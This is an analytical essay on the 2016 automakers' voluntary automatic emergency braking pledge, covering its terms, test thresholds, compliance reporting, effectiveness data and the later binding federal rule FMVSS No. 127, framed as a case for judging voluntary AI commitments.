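# The 2016 automatic emergency braking pledge and what it shows about voluntary AI commitments

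## What the automakers promised and how the terms were set

In March 2016, twenty automakers promised two American safety bodies that they would make automatic emergency braking standard on nearly all the new cars they sold in the United States, though no law required it. All twenty met the target for light vehicles by August 2023, which makes the pledge a useful case for judging later voluntary promises, such as the AI safety commitments that the White House secured from AI companies starting in 2023.

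Automatic emergency braking (AEB) senses an imminent collision ahead and brakes if the driver does not brake enough. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that sets and enforces vehicle safety standards, divides the technology into three parts. Forward collision warning alerts the driver with a light, a sound or a vibration. Crash imminent braking applies the brakes when the driver has not touched the pedal, and dynamic brake support adds force when the driver has pressed it too weakly. The pledge required forward collision warning and crash imminent braking, but not dynamic brake support.

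NHTSA can make a technology compulsory through rulemaking, in which it publishes a proposal, takes public comments and issues a binding final rule. Manufacturers then certify their own vehicles and must recall any that fail the standard. The agency also runs a five-star rating program, which informs buyers but doesn't require manufacturers to do anything. The other safety body, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), is a nonprofit funded by auto insurers. It tests and rates vehicles, and the insurers would pay fewer claims if there were fewer crashes.

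By 2015 NHTSA had reasons to look for an alternative to rulemaking. In *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, the legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst trace how court defeats over its early rules pushed the agency toward recalls by the mid-1980s. When it returned to rulemaking around 2000, it mostly required technologies that automakers were already fitting or planning to fit. Mashaw and Harfst count industry-wide voluntary agreements, which no court can enforce, among the agency's more recent techniques.

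### From ten companies to twenty

AEB was a plausible candidate for such an agreement. It mainly addresses rear-end crashes, and *Auto industry, regulators move slowly on automatic braking* (Lowy, Associated Press, 2016) reported that the United States had about 1.7 million of these a year, which killed more than 200 people and injured 400,000. Yet few buyers got the system without paying extra. *Top U.S. automakers agree to make auto braking standard* (Levin, 2015) cited an IIHS count that 1% of model year 2015 vehicles had it as standard equipment and 26% offered it as an option.

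On September 11, 2015, ten companies committed to making AEB standard on all their new vehicles: Audi, BMW, Ford, General Motors, Mazda, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla, Toyota, Volkswagen and Volvo. They accounted for 57% of US light-vehicle sales in 2014, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. DOT and IIHS Announce Historic Commitment from 10 Automakers* (2015). They had not agreed on a date or a performance standard. NHTSA's administrator at the time, Mark Rosekind, pointed out that regulations were "still available".

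Talks on the details began in October. Sixteen automakers took part, along with two industry trade groups, NHTSA, IIHS and the Canadian auto safety regulator. Consumer groups did not take part, though NHTSA met several of them separately in January 2016. NHTSA was legally required to publish minutes of the talks, but the Associated Press found only those of the first meeting in the public docket. An agency spokesman gave the AP two more sets on request, and safety advocates gave it the fourth.

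According to those minutes, the participants discussed on November 12 letting a system qualify if it cut a car's speed by as little as 5 mph before impact. Each manufacturer could exempt 5% of its vehicles, and models due for redesign or retirement might also be exempt. Discussion of the deadline would start from "the latest date submitted by any automaker". At the next session, on December 9, some companies wanted until the model year beginning in September 2025 to reach 95%. NHTSA and IIHS objected that nobody would take such a slow effort seriously, and the group instead polled the automakers on a September 2022 deadline.

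The minutes contain evidence against both sides of the later argument. The final text kept the 5 mph floor and the 5% exemption, and starting from the slowest company's date plainly meant bargaining on the industry's terms. Such a start is to be expected when any company can decline to join. But for most vehicles, the regulators secured a date three years earlier than the slowest company's, apparently by appealing to how the effort would look.

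On March 17, 2016, IIHS and NHTSA announced that ten more automakers had joined the first ten signatories: Fiat Chrysler, Honda, Hyundai, Jaguar Land Rover, Kia, Maserati, Mitsubishi, Nissan, Porsche and Subaru (IIHS, 2016). Together, the 20 companies accounted for more than 99% of the US market.

### The terms

The text of the pledge is in government docket NHTSA-2015-0101, where an NHTSA official placed the companies' letters eight days later (Beuse, 2016, *Docket Submission of Commitments to Advancing Automatic Emergency Braking Technology*). Each company sent its own letter committing itself "independently and voluntarily", and there is no joint contract. The letters follow one template so closely that Ford left the placeholder "(Name of automaker)" in the clause on deadlines. Fiat Chrysler sent a short note confirming that it "plans to conform", with the blank template attached.

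Each company promised to make AEB standard on "substantially all" its light vehicles, meaning 95% of those it manufactured for US sale in a production year (September 1 to August 31). The deadline depended on gross vehicle weight rating, the maximum a vehicle is rated to weigh when loaded. For vehicles rated at 8,500 pounds or less, the target production year began on September 1, 2022. For those rated between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds, which include large pickups and SUVs, it began on September 1, 2025.

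Under the letters, a company had to fit AEB to 95% of the cars it built from September 1, 2022 to August 31, 2023, although the March 2016 announcement gave the deadline as "no later than Sept. 1, 2022". A company that fitted AEB to 92% of its cars in the first half of that year could still meet the pledge by fitting it to 98% in the second half, if it built the same number of cars in each.

Companies could exclude some vehicles from the count. These included police and other emergency vehicles, and models within twelve months of a redesign or the end of production, so long as the redesigned vehicle had AEB or the old one had no replacement. Cars with manual transmissions could wait until the production year beginning in September 2024. These exemptions came on top of the 5% of counted vehicles that could lack AEB. For example, a company that built 100,000 light cars in 2022–23, including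 10,000 with manual transmissions, would have needed AEB on 95% of the other 90,000, or 85,500 cars, and could have left 14,500 without it.

The group took the timing requirements for the warning from NHTSA's rating program. The alert had to come at least 2.4 seconds before the projected collision when the car ahead was braking, and at least 2.0 seconds before when it was slower but not braking. The pledge omitted another test in NHTSA's procedure, in which the car ahead has stopped.

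From 2017, each company would file a report in the public docket by October 31 each year, giving the proportion of its vehicles that conformed, and could stop reporting once it had reached the target. The wording varied slightly, with Audi and Ford promising to report the share that met the pledge's specifications and BMW the share "with an AEB system". The letters set no penalty for missing the target or withdrawing. They leave companies free to install better systems sooner, and NHTSA free to pursue other initiatives on AEB.

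### The braking test

To qualify, a system had to pass a track test that IIHS already used for its ratings. Under IIHS's *Autonomous Emergency Braking Test Protocol* (2013), a driver approaches a stationary inflatable car at a steady speed, on dry asphalt in daylight, without touching the brake pedal. The testers make at least five valid runs at 20 km/h (about 12 mph) and five at 40 km/h (about 25 mph). For each run, they subtract the speed at impact from the speed just before the system began to brake, then average the results. If the car stops before hitting the target, the impact speed is zero.

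A system passed if it took 10 mph off the car's speed in either test, or 5 mph off in both. (The letters give the upper speed as 24 mph. Critics took this for an unexplained weakening, but 40 km/h is 24.9 mph and the letters refer to the IIHS protocol, so somebody probably just rounded down.)

The energy a crash has to absorb grows with the square of speed. A car slowed from 25 to 15 mph therefore still hits with (15/25)² = 36% of its original kinetic energy, and one slowed from 25 to 20 mph hits with (20/25)² = 64%. The table gives the weakest performance that would pass by each route.

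| Route to a pass | In the 12 mph test | In the 25 mph test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph off at the lower speed | Hits at 2 mph with 3% of its energy | No requirement |
| 10 mph off at the higher speed | No requirement | Hits at 15 mph with 36% of its energy |
| 5 mph off at both speeds | Hits at 7 mph with 34% of its energy | Hits at 20 mph with 64% of its energy |

The top row is the weak spot because a system that nearly stopped a car from 12 mph could qualify even if it did nothing at 25 mph.

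NHTSA and IIHS defended the pass mark by arguing that vehicles with this level of capability were already avoiding crashes on real roads. According to IIHS's *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Front Crash Prevention 2.0 Test Protocol* (2025), the two test scenarios match less than 3% of the police-reported front-to-rear crashes that AEB might affect, although the systems on the road also prevent crashes well outside those scenarios. The test established that a car had a working system of a known kind, but it was close to useless as a measure of how good the system was.

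### Objections and replies

Safety advocates attacked the pledge the day it was announced. In the Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Calls NHTSA-Auto Industry Secret Automatic Emergency Braking (AEB) Deal* (2016), executive director Clarence Ditlow called it "inadequate, unenforceable and expensive". Ditlow wanted a test at 40 mph and objected that companies could keep selling AEB in costly option packages until 2022. He added that an earlier transportation secretary, Brock Adams, had set a precedent for scrapping such a deal by throwing out a predecessor's voluntary agreement with the industry on passive restraints. *Automakers agree to put automatic braking in cars by 2022* (Lowy, 2016) reported that Ditlow also told the Associated Press that standards this low would save few lives, if any.

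Consumer Watchdog's *January 12, 2016 Petition Requesting AEB Rulemaking* (2016) makes the fullest version of the case. Ditlow, Joan Claybrook (who had run NHTSA under President Carter) and Harvey Rosenfield of Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, sent it as a letter to Rosekind that May. They cited a 2012 NHTSA study that estimated that crash imminent braking able to cut a car's speed from 25 to 10 mph would save only 38 to 63 lives a year. The pledge required a smaller reduction in speed. Honda was already selling cars that could brake from 40 mph and stop before hitting a stationary vehicle, Toyota planned AEB on 25 of its 30 models by 2017, and Volvo planned it on every model by 2018. The advocates concluded that the terms protected the automakers that were furthest behind.

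The figure for lives is fair, but it uses the measure on which a low-speed system looks worst, since rear-end crashes injure far more people than they kill. The advocates had a stronger point about enforcement. Under a federal standard, NHTSA would test for compliance and a failure would lead to a mandatory recall, whereas a company that fell short of the pledge had no obligation to anyone. They went too far in writing that the text did not specify what companies would report, because the letters in the docket include a promise of annual figures. A company could still abandon the pledge, but it would have had trouble doing so unnoticed.

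Claybrook objected that the long lead time spared companies from redesigning vehicles earlier than they had planned and was "all about the auto companies saving money". Rosekind replied that rulemaking was so cumbersome that a voluntary agreement would probably get AEB into all cars sooner; NHTSA estimated three years sooner. IIHS spokesman Russ Rader made a different argument, telling Lowy that a complicated regulation could hamper companies still developing a fast-changing technology.

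Claybrook conceded that federal rulemaking was too slow, and blamed the cost-benefit analyses that the White House insisted on. But Claybrook argued that an AEB rule should go faster than most, because AEB was already on sale and NHTSA would not need to prove it feasible. The advocates also quoted the transportation secretary, Anthony Foxx, as saying that notice-and-comment rulemaking takes three to four years. NHTSA later gave a figure of often six to ten years in the Federal Register (2017), but it included the research beforehand and the time until all new vehicles complied, while Foxx was describing only the procedure for making a rule. By NHTSA's estimate, a rule begun in early 2016 would have taken full effect somewhere between 2022 and 2026. The pledge's main deadline, August 2023, falls toward the early end of that range.

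### The petition for a binding rule

In January 2016, while the talks on the pledge were still going on, Consumer Watchdog, the Center for Auto Safety and Claybrook petitioned NHTSA to start a rulemaking that would require all three AEB functions, including dynamic brake support, on every light vehicle. The law gave the agency 120 days to grant or deny the petition. NHTSA acknowledged receipt in February but missed the May deadline.

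On November 23 the petitioners sued in federal court in Washington. They asked the judge to order NHTSA to decide on their petition within 30 days, according to the Center for Auto Safety's *Consumer Advocates Sue NHTSA for Ignoring Automatic Emergency Braking Petition* (2016). The suit could not have forced NHTSA to write a rule.

NHTSA denied the petition on January 18, 2017, two days before the Obama administration left office. It argued in the Federal Register that the pledge, together with its own star ratings and those of IIHS and Consumer Reports, would bring benefits "substantially similar" to a rule's, and sooner. It had no evidence of a market failure, which a presidential order tells agencies to identify before they regulate. It also preferred to work on other rules, such as one on AEB for heavy trucks. The denial was without prejudice, and NHTSA noted that it could begin a rulemaking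 later if one proved necessary.

The argument about market failure is partly circular. NHTSA saw no failure because the ratings and the pledge were working, so the case against a binding rule depended in part on companies keeping a nonbinding promise. Some complained that nobody could enforce the promise, and the agency's only real reply was that it would monitor the companies and keep the option of regulating. It did regulate years later with FMVSS No. 127, a federal standard requiring AEB on new light vehicles. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) kept the standard's compliance date at September 2029.

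## How compliance was measured and why the companies complied

### What the companies reported

The pledge had no penalties, so the annual reports were the main way to hold companies to it. Each report used what NHTSA called a standard reporting format and gave the number of vehicles the company had built in the production year and the number that conformed. NHTSA and IIHS published each company's percentage. Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products for buyers, helped monitor compliance and kept its own count of the models that had AEB as standard on every trim level.

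Each company had to attest that its AEB passed the warning and braking tests, and the letters that Beuse placed in the docket do not provide for an audit of the test results or the production counts. A false claim about braking would still have been risky, because IIHS was running the same test for its own ratings. IIHS's *Four automakers meet automatic emergency braking commitments ahead of 2022 target* (2019) reported that many standard systems earned its top grade, "superior", when the pledge required only "advanced". Outsiders had no comparable way to check the production counts.

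Some of the published numbers don't match. NHTSA gave BMW 58% and Kia 5% in its first update, in December 2017, but the table it published two years later has 28% and 11% for the same year, with no explanation. Both companies ended up far above the target, so the discrepancy doesn't change the outcome, but an auditor would probably have asked about it.

The early figures also understate how many cars had some form of AEB. Jaguar Land Rover was listed at 0% for four years in a row, although Consumer Reports found AEB standard on all of its 2021 models. The company had not reported that its systems met the pledge's requirements, according to IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020). Its figure rose to 60% a year later, partly, perhaps, because it began reporting systems its cars already had.

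The figures could overstate compliance because the companies had promised to make AEB standard but could count every car built with it, including those whose buyers had paid extra. Consumer Reports found AEB standard on only 19% of 2017 models. The distinction matters less when close to 95% of cars have AEB, because few optional features are bought that often.

The weakest part of the system was that a company could stop reporting once it had reached the target. Honda fitted AEB to 96% of its vehicles in 2020–21 but then slipped to 93%, which IIHS attributed to supply chain issues in *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022). IIHS still included Honda among the fifteen companies that had fulfilled the pledge, because it counted any company that had ever reached 95%. Only fourteen were at or above 95% in the 2022 table, and IIHS had carried over earlier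 figures for two of them, BMW and Tesla, because they filed no reports that year. The public knew about Honda's lapse only because Honda had kept reporting when it no longer had to. Honda was back at 100% the following year.

### The record from 2017 to 2023

The table shows how many companies had met the target for light vehicles by the end of each production year, and the percentages for the six furthest behind in 2020. For 2017 and 2018, the count is the number of companies at 95% or more.

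| Year to August | Companies at target | Fiat Chrysler (Stellantis from 2021) | General Motors | Jaguar Land Rover | Porsche | Maserati | Mitsubishi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2 | 6 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 3 |
| 2018 | 2 | 10 | 24 | 0 | 8 | 27 | 6 |
| 2019 | 4 | 10 | 29 | 0 | 38 | 69 | 5 |
| 2020 | 10 | 14 | 47 | 0 | 55 | 48 | 39 |
| 2021 | 12 | 43 | 58 | 60 | 59 | 72 | 92 |
| 2022 | 15 | 96 | 73 | 75 | 70 | 71 | 99 |
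| 2023 | 20 | 96 (carried over) | 98 | 99 | 96 | 96 | 100 |

The pledge had no interim milestones, and several companies left most of the work until late. Stellantis, formed by the merger of Fiat Chrysler and Peugeot, went from 43% to 96% in a single year. General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati and Porsche each gained 24 to 26 percentage points in the final year. In the summer of 2021, an observer could reasonably have predicted from these companies' progress that the pledge would fail.

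IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (December 2023) reported that all twenty automakers had fulfilled the pledge. For BMW, Stellantis, Tesla and Toyota, it relied on figures from earlier years. The evidence is weakest for Stellantis, which had met the threshold only once, by one percentage point, and whose figure for the target year repeats the earlier one.

A separate dataset makes a large relapse unlikely. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), through which automakers share data with NHTSA, covers nine companies with about 80% of the US market, including Stellantis and Toyota. PARTS's *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024) found AEB on 94% of their model year 2023 vehicles, even counting heavy-duty pickups. But that figure also comes from the manufacturers, and PARTS did not test how well the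 systems performed.

### The heavier vehicles

Progress was slower on vehicles rated between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds, which only a handful of the companies build for the US market. In 2020 Ford had AEB on 62% of them, Fiat Chrysler on 11% and Nissan on 9%, while General Motors and Mercedes-Benz had it on none. By August 2023 Mercedes-Benz and Nissan had reached 100%, Ford 78%, Stellantis 47% and General Motors 6%.

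General Motors had nevertheless already met the 2026 target, as IIHS interprets it. On that reading a company needs AEB on 95% of all its vehicles up to 10,000 pounds, and lighter vehicles can make up for heavier ones. Suppose that a share L of a company's light vehicles has AEB, a share H of its heavier ones does, and heavier vehicles make up a share h of the total. The company meets the target if

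(1 − h)L + hH ≥ 0.95

When L is above 95% and H below it, this gives

h ≤ (L − 0.95) / (L − H)

IIHS said that General Motors passed in 2023, so heavier vehicles can have made up no more than (0.98 − 0.95) / (0.98 − 0.06), or about 3.3%, of its production. At that limit, 100,000 vehicles would include about 3,300 heavier ones, of which about 3,100 would lack AEB. This limit is inferred from rounded percentages, and the rounding alone could put it anywhere between 2.7% and 3.8%.

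The same formula explains why Stellantis finished last. It had AEB on a far larger share of its heavier vehicles than General Motors did. But only 96% of its light vehicles had AEB, so it could pass only if heavier vehicles were at most about 2% of its production. Ford had AEB on 98% of its light vehicles and 78% of its heavier ones, so it could have passed with heavier vehicles as up to 15% of its production.

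The companies may have promised more than a fleet-wide average. NHTSA (2016) told the public in a fact sheet that AEB would be standard on "virtually all trucks" in the heavier class by September 2025. Honda built no such vehicles for the US, but wrote in its letter that if it ever did, it would put AEB on "substantially all" of them. Both passages read most naturally as a separate target for that class, which General Motors would have missed by a wide margin in 2023. The template is ambiguous because it defines "substantially all" as 95% of vehicles without specifying whether each weight class has to reach that level.

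IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (December 2, 2026) declared the last target met. Stellantis had reported AEB on 100% of its heavier vehicles for the year to August, and the other four companies that build such vehicles had qualified earlier. IIHS acknowledged that there was no separate target for heavier vehicles. It said Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Stellantis had equipped all of theirs, but gave no new figures for Ford or General Motors.

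Having AEB also doesn't guarantee that it works well. Two months earlier, IIHS (2026) had published its first crash-avoidance ratings for cargo vans and heavy-duty pickups, and "marginal" and "poor" ratings were common. Those tests are much harder than the pledge's, so a vehicle can conform to the pledge and still do badly on them.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Some companies would almost certainly have fitted AEB without the pledge. Tesla and Mercedes-Benz had it on more than 95% of their vehicles in the first year of reporting. Toyota fitted it to 1.4 million of the 2.5 million vehicles it built that year, and must have planned much of that before March 2016. The pledge's effect on the other companies is harder to determine.

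PARTS called the pledge "instrumental in the quick rise of AEB" but didn't compare that rise with anything. In 2019, NHTSA's acting administrator, James Owens, cited the numbers as confirmation of the faster rollout the agency had predicted. The numbers showed that the rollout was fast, but not that the pledge had sped it up. Neither PARTS nor the annual updates from NHTSA and IIHS tried to isolate the pledge's effect.

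The trend before the pledge consists of only two data points, which are compatible with the pledge having had a huge effect or none. In the PARTS data, AEB was on 4.0% of model year 2015 vehicles and 8.7% of model year 2016 vehicles. Companies had designed most of the 2016 vehicles, and built many of them, before they signed. If adoption had kept rising by 4.7 points a year, it would have reached about 42% by 2023, far below the 94% that PARTS recorded. But new technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first and then quickly. If the ratio of vehicles with AEB to vehicles without it had kept growing by a factor of about 2.3 a year, as it did from 2015 to 2016, adoption would have reached 97% by 2023.

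Comparing AEB with features that nobody had pledged to install is more informative. The table gives the percentage of vehicles in the PARTS data that have each feature.

| Model year | AEB | Lane departure warning | Adaptive cruise control | Blind spot warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4.0 | 12.6 | 4.7 | 25.1 |
| 2016 | 8.7 | 16.2 | 8.6 | 31.8 |
| 2018 | 39.0 | 48.0 | 35.6 | 43.8 |
| 2020 | 71.4 | 73.0 | 52.5 | 60.7 |
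| 2023 | 94.0 | 92.5 | 68.2 | 73.3 |

Lane departure warning spread almost as widely as AEB without any pledge, which suggests the pledge may not have mattered. But lane departure warning typically relies on a forward-facing camera, which many AEB systems also use. Once a company has put that camera in every car for AEB, adding lane departure warning costs little. Alternatively, companies may have installed cameras to support several features at once, which made AEB cheap to add.

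Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, is a better comparison. It uses radar or cameras, as AEB does, and it spread at nearly the same pace until 2018. By 2023 it was 26 percentage points behind. Cheaper sensors should have helped both features, so falling costs alone don't explain the gap. Some of the gap must reflect marketing, since companies can charge for a convenience like adaptive cruise control and have less reason to include it for free. The rest reflects several pressures specific to AEB, including the pledge.

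### The other pressures

The IIHS awards, which automakers like to advertise, can help explain why AEB systems got better than the pledge required, but not why they ended up on the cheapest cars. The awards gave companies a reason to develop and offer good systems, but for years a company could win without making AEB standard. Stellantis (2020) announced in December that the Ram 1500 pickup had earned a Top Safety Pick award, which applied only to trucks equipped with optional pedestrian AEB and better headlights. AEB was standard on the more expensive versions of the truck, but buyers of the two cheaper ones had to add an equipment package to get it. In the production year that had just ended, Fiat Chrysler had fitted conforming AEB to 14% of its light vehicles. IIHS did not require front crash prevention to be standard equipment until the 2026 awards.

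NHTSA's ratings put less pressure on the companies than they might have expected. In *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP)* (2015), four months before it filed the letters, the agency finalized its plan to recommend models with AEB to buyers. When the companies signed, it was also planning to include AEB in its star ratings from model year 2018. The recommendations went ahead, but according to a notice by NHTSA (2025), the star ratings still covered only frontal crashes, side impacts and rollovers, so a car without AEB could still get five stars.

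Foreign mandates are a more plausible explanation for some companies' compliance than for others'. The European Union required AEB on newly approved car models from July 2022 and on all new cars from July 2024, and Japan began with new domestic models in November 2021. Those dates are close to the pledge's deadline, and Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati and Porsche build cars in Europe and sell many there. General Motors, by contrast, sold its main European business in 2017.

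The companies faced a real threat of a US rule when they signed. In October 2015 NHTSA had agreed to start a rulemaking on AEB for trucks above 10,000 pounds, as the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reported, so the agency was willing to regulate the technology. The threat to carmakers receded when NHTSA denied the advocates' petition in January 2017, and returned in November 2021, when Congress ordered a rule for passenger vehicles. But NHTSA did not publish its proposal until May 2023, and the proposal would have given carmakers four years after adoption to comply. A company worried only about the law could have waited until at least 2027. The prospect of regulation is therefore a good explanation of why companies signed, but it does little to explain why the stragglers finished by August 2023.

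Planned redesigns probably account for much of the steady growth in the middle years, since it is cheaper to add sensors when a model is changing anyway. They are a less convincing explanation for Stellantis, because a company doesn't redesign half its range in a year. Stellantis already had working systems and was selling them as options, as the Ram shows. Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety had warned about this practice in 2016, correctly predicting that companies would use the time they had been given. But the practice largely ended shortly before the deadline, which suggests that the deadline influenced the companies.

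The pledge gave the companies a deadline, and publicity made it harder to ignore. In 2019 David Friedman of Consumer Reports named General Motors, Fiat Chrysler, Mitsubishi and Jaguar Land Rover as "letting their customers down", and said that continued delay would signal the need for a mandatory standard. In 2021, in Consumer Reports' *Two more automakers cross finish line in race to fulfill automatic braking*, Friedman told Stellantis and General Motors to "pick up the pace". A General Motors spokesman responded that month that the company "remains on track", according to GM Authority's *General Motors Behind In Equipping Vehicles With Automatic Emergency Braking* (2021).

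The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from within General Motors. By August 2023 it had AEB on 98% of its light vehicles, which had to reach 95% that year, but on only 6% of its heavier ones, which had no such target that year. Cheaper sensors and AEB's general popularity had not been enough to get it onto most of the heavier vehicles. The comparison is imperfect because IIHS did not rate heavy-duty pickups for crash avoidance until 2026, and their buyers may care about different things. Still, this comparison and the jumps of more than 20 percentage points that four companies made in the final year are fairly strong evidence that the pledge sped up the slowest companies. It probably made little difference to Tesla or Mercedes-Benz. The number of years it saved across the industry is unknown, since NHTSA's estimate of three was a forecast that the compliance figures cannot confirm.

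## The effect on crashes and the federal rule that followed

### How well AEB works

AEB prevents about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the back of another vehicle, a figure that IIHS and PARTS arrived at separately. IIHS's president, David Harkey, told legislators at a briefing that forward collision warning alone cuts these crashes by 27% and that AEB, which comes with a warning, cuts them by 50% (IIHS, 2023). The estimates go back to a 2017 study by IIHS researcher Jessica Cicchino, who compared the rear-end crash rates of vehicles with and without the systems. IIHS later reported that vehicles with a warning had lower crash rates for all five automakers in the study, although only three of the differences were statistically significant (quoted in InsuranceNewsNet, *Insurance Institute for Highway Safety Issues Public Comment to DOT*, 2023).

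PARTS had far more data. For PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), analysts matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles from nine automakers with police reports from 16 states. They found 7.7 million of the vehicles in crashes between 2016 and 2023. Comparing crashes per car would have been misleading, because cars with AEB are newer and their owners may drive more or less than other people. PARTS instead counted two kinds of crash. In one, the car hit the vehicle ahead, which AEB should help prevent. In the other, someone else hit the car from behind. AEB should not affect those crashes, so they indicate how much time the cars spend in traffic. If S is the number of crashes of the first kind and C the number of the second, then

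effectiveness = 1 − (S/C with AEB) ÷ (S/C without AEB)

PARTS also adjusted for the driver's age, alcohol, weather, speed limit, model year and other factors. It estimated that AEB cut front-to-rear crashes by 49%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 50%. The reduction grew from 46% for model years 2015–2017 to 52% for 2021–2023.

The adjustments can matter a lot, as the results for pedestrian AEB, which also brakes for people on foot, show. For every thousand times they were hit from behind by another car, cars with pedestrian AEB hit 14.3 pedestrians, cyclists or other people outside vehicles, compared with 19.5 for cars without it. The raw reduction is 26%, but PARTS's adjusted estimate was only 9%. Newer cars have fewer crashes for many reasons, and without a correction the effects of all of them would be attributed to AEB. Harkey's figure for pedestrian AEB was 27%, three times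 PARTS's. The two are hard to reconcile, and it would be unwise to rely on the higher one.

In November 2025, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* broke the results down by the worst injury in each crash.

| Worst injury in the crash | Reduction from AEB in front-to-rear crashes | Reduction from pedestrian AEB in crashes with people outside vehicles |
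|---|---|---|
| Any, or none | 49.1% | 8.5% (injury crashes only) |
| Moderate or worse | 55.3% | 7.9% |
| Serious or fatal | 41.8% | 10.0% |

The figure for serious and fatal front-to-rear crashes is lower than the others but still large. Clarence Ditlow warned that the pledge would save few lives. That may be true of a system that barely passed the pledge's test, but companies were selling better ones, so the 49% measures the effect of AEB as sold, not the effect of meeting the pledge's minimum.

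PARTS knew only whether a car had AEB when it left the factory, and some drivers may have switched it off. The method also overstates the benefit if cars that brake hard on their own get hit from behind more often, because it counts the extra hits as extra time in traffic. PARTS defends its choice of comparison by citing research that used actual miles travelled.

The benefit also varies by vehicle. AEB was about 4% more effective for each 1,000-pound decrease in a vehicle's weight rating, and it did much worse on heavy-duty pickups, the class the pledge covered last. It was also less effective when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, a bus or a large truck.

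### How many crashes the pledge prevented

The pledge's sponsors promoted it with an IIHS forecast that AEB would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries in the time a regulation would have needed to take full effect. Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication, reported the estimate in 2016 but wrongly credited it to NHTSA. IIHS later projected that 42,000 crashes would be prevented by 2025.

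These figures are projections, not counts. Such a projection has to multiply the number of extra cars that have AEB because of the pledge, the rate at which those cars would otherwise run into others, and the share of those crashes that AEB prevents. If AEB prevents half of them, preventing 28,000 crashes requires enough extra cars to have caused 56,000 without it. That is about 3% of the roughly 2.1 million rear-end crashes that NHTSA later counted in the United States for 2015, which is not unreasonable.

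The number of extra cars is the weak input because it depends on how many companies would have fitted AEB without the pledge, which can't be determined from the compliance data.

The PARTS data allow a rough estimate of how many crashes AEB itself prevented. Cars with AEB ran into the vehicle ahead in 115,223 of the crashes studied. If AEB cut the number by 49.1%, there would have been about 226,000 without it, so it prevented roughly 111,000 crashes in 16 states among nine companies' vehicles. That is well above IIHS's national projections for the pledge, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the 111,000 includes crashes avoided by Toyotas and Subarus that would have had AEB without the pledge.

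### What the pledge left out

The pledge's braking tests were run at no more than 25 mph, in daylight, with a car as the target. Most of the deaths that AEB might prevent happen in other conditions. NHTSA counted 1,798 fatal crashes in 2019 in which the front of a light vehicle hit the vehicle ahead. Only 16 were on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, while 684 were on roads with a limit of 65 mph or more. That year the fronts of light vehicles also struck and killed 4,069 pedestrians, 77% of them in the dark.

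IIHS tested these harder cases and reported the results in its 2023 comment to NHTSA. It drove six recent models at a stationary dummy car, three times at each speed. Five avoided the car every time at 31 and 37 mph, but only three did at 43 mph. In a separate trial, none of three vehicles avoided a dummy motorcycle at 43 mph.

The pedestrian results were worse. Of 194 systems on model year 2023 vehicles that IIHS rated in daylight, 33 avoided the pedestrian dummy in every condition. Of 114 rated at night, 12 did. The car drove straight in these tests, but about 40% of police-reported pedestrian crashes involve a turning vehicle, and IIHS had found pedestrian AEB ineffective in those crashes.

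Automatic emergency braking systems have improved since. WBHM's *Crash prevention technology shows ‘huge potential’* quoted David Aylor, who runs IIHS's testing of crash-avoidance systems, as saying in late 2024 that many systems now earned its top rating, up from a handful a few years earlier. The systems still performed worse at night. In December 2026, IIHS wrote that current systems can typically detect pedestrians, and partly credited its own tests for the improvement.

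NHTSA reported less favorable results from its preliminary tests of model year 2025 vehicles. In its press release *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, it said the systems had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light, but it gave no pass rates. The two accounts are compatible, since a system can earn a good rating and still occasionally hit the test dummy.

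PARTS found that AEB prevented fewer real-world crashes than average in models that had failed the track braking tests in NHTSA's rating program.

### The binding rule

In the Bipartisan Infrastructure Law, signed on November 15, 2021, Congress ordered NHTSA to require AEB on all new passenger vehicles but left the performance standards to the agency. NHTSA published its proposed rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2023), in the Federal Register in June 2023 and received more than a thousand comments. It published the final rule, FMVSS No. 127, in May 2024. NHTSA added pedestrian AEB under its general authority over vehicle safety because Congress had not specifically asked for it.

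| | The pledge | FMVSS No. 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead, driver does not brake | 10 mph off in a test at 12 or 25 mph, or 5 mph off in both | No contact at up to 50 mph |
| Vehicle ahead, driver brakes too weakly | No requirement | No contact at up to 62 mph |
| Pedestrians | No requirement | No contact in tests in daylight and darkness |
| Braking for no reason | No requirement | Two tests for false activation |
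| Malfunctions | No requirement | System must alert the driver |
| Coverage | 95% of vehicles, after exemptions | All new vehicles up to 10,000 pounds |

A car stopping from 50 mph loses about six times as much kinetic energy as one slowing from 25 to 15 mph, which was enough to pass the pledge's test. The federal rule also requires the systems to work beyond the tested speeds, at up to 90 mph when the car is approaching another vehicle and 45 mph when it is approaching a pedestrian.

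NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year, at an annual cost of $354 million. It expected most vehicles to need only better software and 5% to need an additional radar. The estimated cost is at most $680,000 for each life saved or equivalent reduction in injuries, compared with the $11.6 million at which the Department of Transportation values a life.

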